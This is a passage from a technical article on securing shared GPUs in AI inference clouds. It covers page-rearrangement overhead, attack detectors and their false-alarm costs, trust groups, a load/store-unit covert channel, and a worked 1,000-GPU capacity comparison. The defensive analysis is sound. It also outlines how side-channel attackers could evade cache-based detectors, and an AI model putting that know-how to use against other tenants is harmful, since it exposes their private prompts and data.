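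The paper reports no slowdown in prefill or decode once a model was running. Loading took longer, by 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. The paper gives the rate as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but its measurements fit 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per billion parameters, or a little under 0.6 seconds per gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. As with encrypted transfers, the delay matters mainly to a provider that switches models often. If a provider switched after every 10 seconds of work, an extra 9.1 seconds of loading would cut throughput nearly in half.

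An operator can also rearrange the pages while the model is running, which takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues found that performance was stable when the pages were rearranged every 1,500 steps. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and all work stops during the rearrangement, the pause adds 1.5 seconds to every 30 seconds of work, or 5 percent. Arranging the pages once at start-up is enough against an attacker who copies the memory only once.

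### Isolating tenants only when an attack seems likely

With a good detector, a provider could let tenants share freely and separate them only after an alarm. At other times, isolation would leave no capacity unused, and the only overhead would be the monitoring. The detector could look for unusual cache misses, bus traffic or rates of kernel launches. Prime+Probe, for example, repeatedly fills the same cache sets, which causes a regular pattern of evictions.

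Some of the signals most useful for detecting attacks are also useful to attackers, such as the NVLink counters used in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. A provider therefore has to monitor these signals without giving tenants access to them.

*ShadowScope* (2025) monitors a GPU by comparing a program's activity with recordings of normal runs. In one test, an attacker made a small image model skip its second layer, and the system detected that the layer was missing. A version with monitoring units built into every SM slowed programs by 0.4 to 9.2 percent, or 4.6 percent on average.

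These tests covered tampering with a program, not spying on one. The method also needs a recording of each program's normal behaviour, which a provider doesn't have for a new customer's program. The 4.6 percent is therefore an estimate of the monitoring overhead, not of how many spies such a system would catch.

False alarms could reduce throughput more than the monitoring does. Kimpson's power-based detector, designed for inspectors rather than for catching spies, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single GPU. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but 1,000 GPUs with the same rate would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. If each alarm separated two tenants for an hour and required one extra GPU, useful work per GPU would fall to 1/1.114, or about 90%, of its level without false alarms.

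If one GPU-hour in 10,000 contained an attack and the detector caught them all, it would still raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. A tenant could also abuse automatic isolation by triggering alarms on purpose to get a private GPU at the price of a shared one.

Mohammadi and colleagues note that attackers who only observe are hard to detect, while those who interfere with a system often leave traces. The attacker in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* does little more than observe, and would probably escape a detector that monitors the caches because its kernel hardly uses memory. A provider could instead look for programs that repeatedly run slightly longer than one time slice, but harmless programs may do this too, and the attacker could vary how long its kernel runs.

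Detection also takes time, so it offers little protection to a private prompt that passes through the GPU once. Noise helps most in this case, while a detector works best when the attacker needs many readings, so the two defences can support each other. If noise forces an attacker to observe a model for an hour instead of a minute, the detector has 60 times as long to detect the attack. But the attacker can pause between readings to look less suspicious, as long as the secret doesn't change in the meantime.

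### Why small trust groups strand more capacity

A trust group is a set of tenants that share GPUs only with each other. The simplest group is a single customer with several programs. A provider can also group customers by how sensitive their work is, such as by keeping hospitals apart from hobbyists. This works only if the provider checks who joins, since an attacker could claim to have confidential work in order to share a GPU with hospitals.

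Tenants in the same group can still spy on each other. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* demonstrates a covert channel between two processes on the same SMs. The sender overloads the units that check whether data is in an SM's own cache, and the receiver detects the delay. The channel's usable bit rate rose from the V100 to the A100 and again to the H100, partly because newer GPUs have more SMs that can carry a signal at the same time. A malicious library in one tenant's software could use this channel to pass secrets to another tenant's program.

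Grouping also requires more spare capacity. Demand varies, so a provider needs a reserve for peaks. Suppose each tenant uses μ GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and tenants' peaks are independent. A group of *m* tenants then has an average demand of *m*μ and a standard deviation of σ√*m*. To have enough capacity 99 percent of the time, the group needs about

*m*μ + 2.33 σ√*m*

The reserve per tenant is 2.33σ/√*m* in a group of *m* tenants, so it shrinks as the group grows. The same square root appears in the averaging of noise, because random peaks partly cancel when a provider combines many tenants, just as random errors do when an attacker combines many readings.

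For tenants that use one GPU on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Tenants per group | Reserve per tenant (GPUs) | Average share of GPUs in use |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 63% |
| 25 | 0.23 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 90% |

The formula assumes normally distributed demand, which is a rough approximation for very small groups. It also ignores rounding up to whole GPUs, which wastes the most capacity in small groups. On the other hand, tenants' peaks offset each other less than the formula predicts, because many companies are busiest during the same office hours. If all tenants peaked together, each would need the same reserve in a large group as in a small one.

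### A fleet of 1,000 GPUs

The following example compares the arrangements for one mix of customers. For every large tenant there are 20 small ones, and enough customers are waiting to fill the fleet in that proportion. The assumptions are:

- The provider has 125 servers with eight H100s each.
- A large tenant needs eight GPUs half of the time and 12 the other half, so it uses 10 on average.
- A small tenant needs 12 percent of a GPU half of the time and nothing the other half, so it uses 0.06 on average.
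- Demand varies independently between tenants. Tenants who share have enough capacity at least 99 percent of the time, and the others reserve their own peak.
- Programs on the same GPU do not slow each other, and switching between them takes no time.
- With trust groups, each large tenant is a group of its own, and small tenants form groups of 20.
- With MIG, each small tenant has the smallest instance, seven to a GPU, and large tenants have undivided GPUs.

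One large and 20 small tenants together do 10 + 20 × 0.06 = 11.2 GPUs' worth of useful work on average. With free sharing, the provider can combine everybody's reserves. The standard deviation for each such set of tenants is √(2² + 20 × 0.06²), or about 2.02, so the number of sets *N* that fit follows from

11.2*N* + 2.33 × 2.02 × √*N* = 1,000

This gives about 85.4 sets, or 11.7 GPUs per set. The table includes fractions of a set so that a few leftover GPUs don't distort the comparison. In a trust group of 20 small tenants, two GPUs can serve 16 active tenants at once, and more than 16 are active only about 0.1 percent of the time.

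| Arrangement | GPUs for one large tenant | GPUs for 20 small tenants | Useful work from 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free sharing | 11.7 for both together | (included) | 957 |
| Trust groups | 12 | 2 | 800 |
| MIG for small tenants | 12 | 2.9 | 754 |
| Whole GPUs | 12 | 20 | 350 |
| Whole servers | 16 | 160 | 64 |

Whole servers do little useful work mainly because small tenants occupy 160 of every 176 GPUs but do only 11 percent of the work. A fleet with only large tenants would do 625 GPUs' worth of useful work on whole servers. A provider with this mix would probably keep whole servers for large tenants and use MIG for small ones. The tenants that occupied 176 GPUs would then need 18.9, and the fleet would do 594 GPUs' worth of useful work.

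Trust groups do better than MIG here only because 20 small tenants trust each other. If those tenants trusted each other only in groups of five, each group would need its own GPU, and the fleet's useful work would fall to 700. With groups of two, it would fall to 509. A provider whose small customers are mostly strangers would therefore serve more of them with MIG.

The advantage of free sharing depends heavily on tenants' demand peaking independently. If all large tenants needed 12 GPUs at the same time, free sharing would do about 844 GPUs' worth of useful work, not much more than trust groups. The example leaves out contention slowdown, which would reduce the figure for free sharing most, and encryption overhead for tenants who want confidential computing.

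Each arrangement leaves different leaks open:

| Arrangement | Remaining leaks |
|---|---|
| Free sharing | Time slices, L2 cache, TLBs and contention inside SMs, plus the leaks between whole GPUs |
| Trust groups | All of these within a group; the leaks between whole GPUs across groups |
| MIG for small tenants | Memory barriers and the shared bus between instances, plus the leaks between whole GPUs |
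| Whole GPUs | NVLink traffic and contention for the server's main memory |
| Whole servers | Contention on the data-centre network, radio emissions and power draw |

In every arrangement, the operator of a chatbot still has to separate its users' prompt caches.
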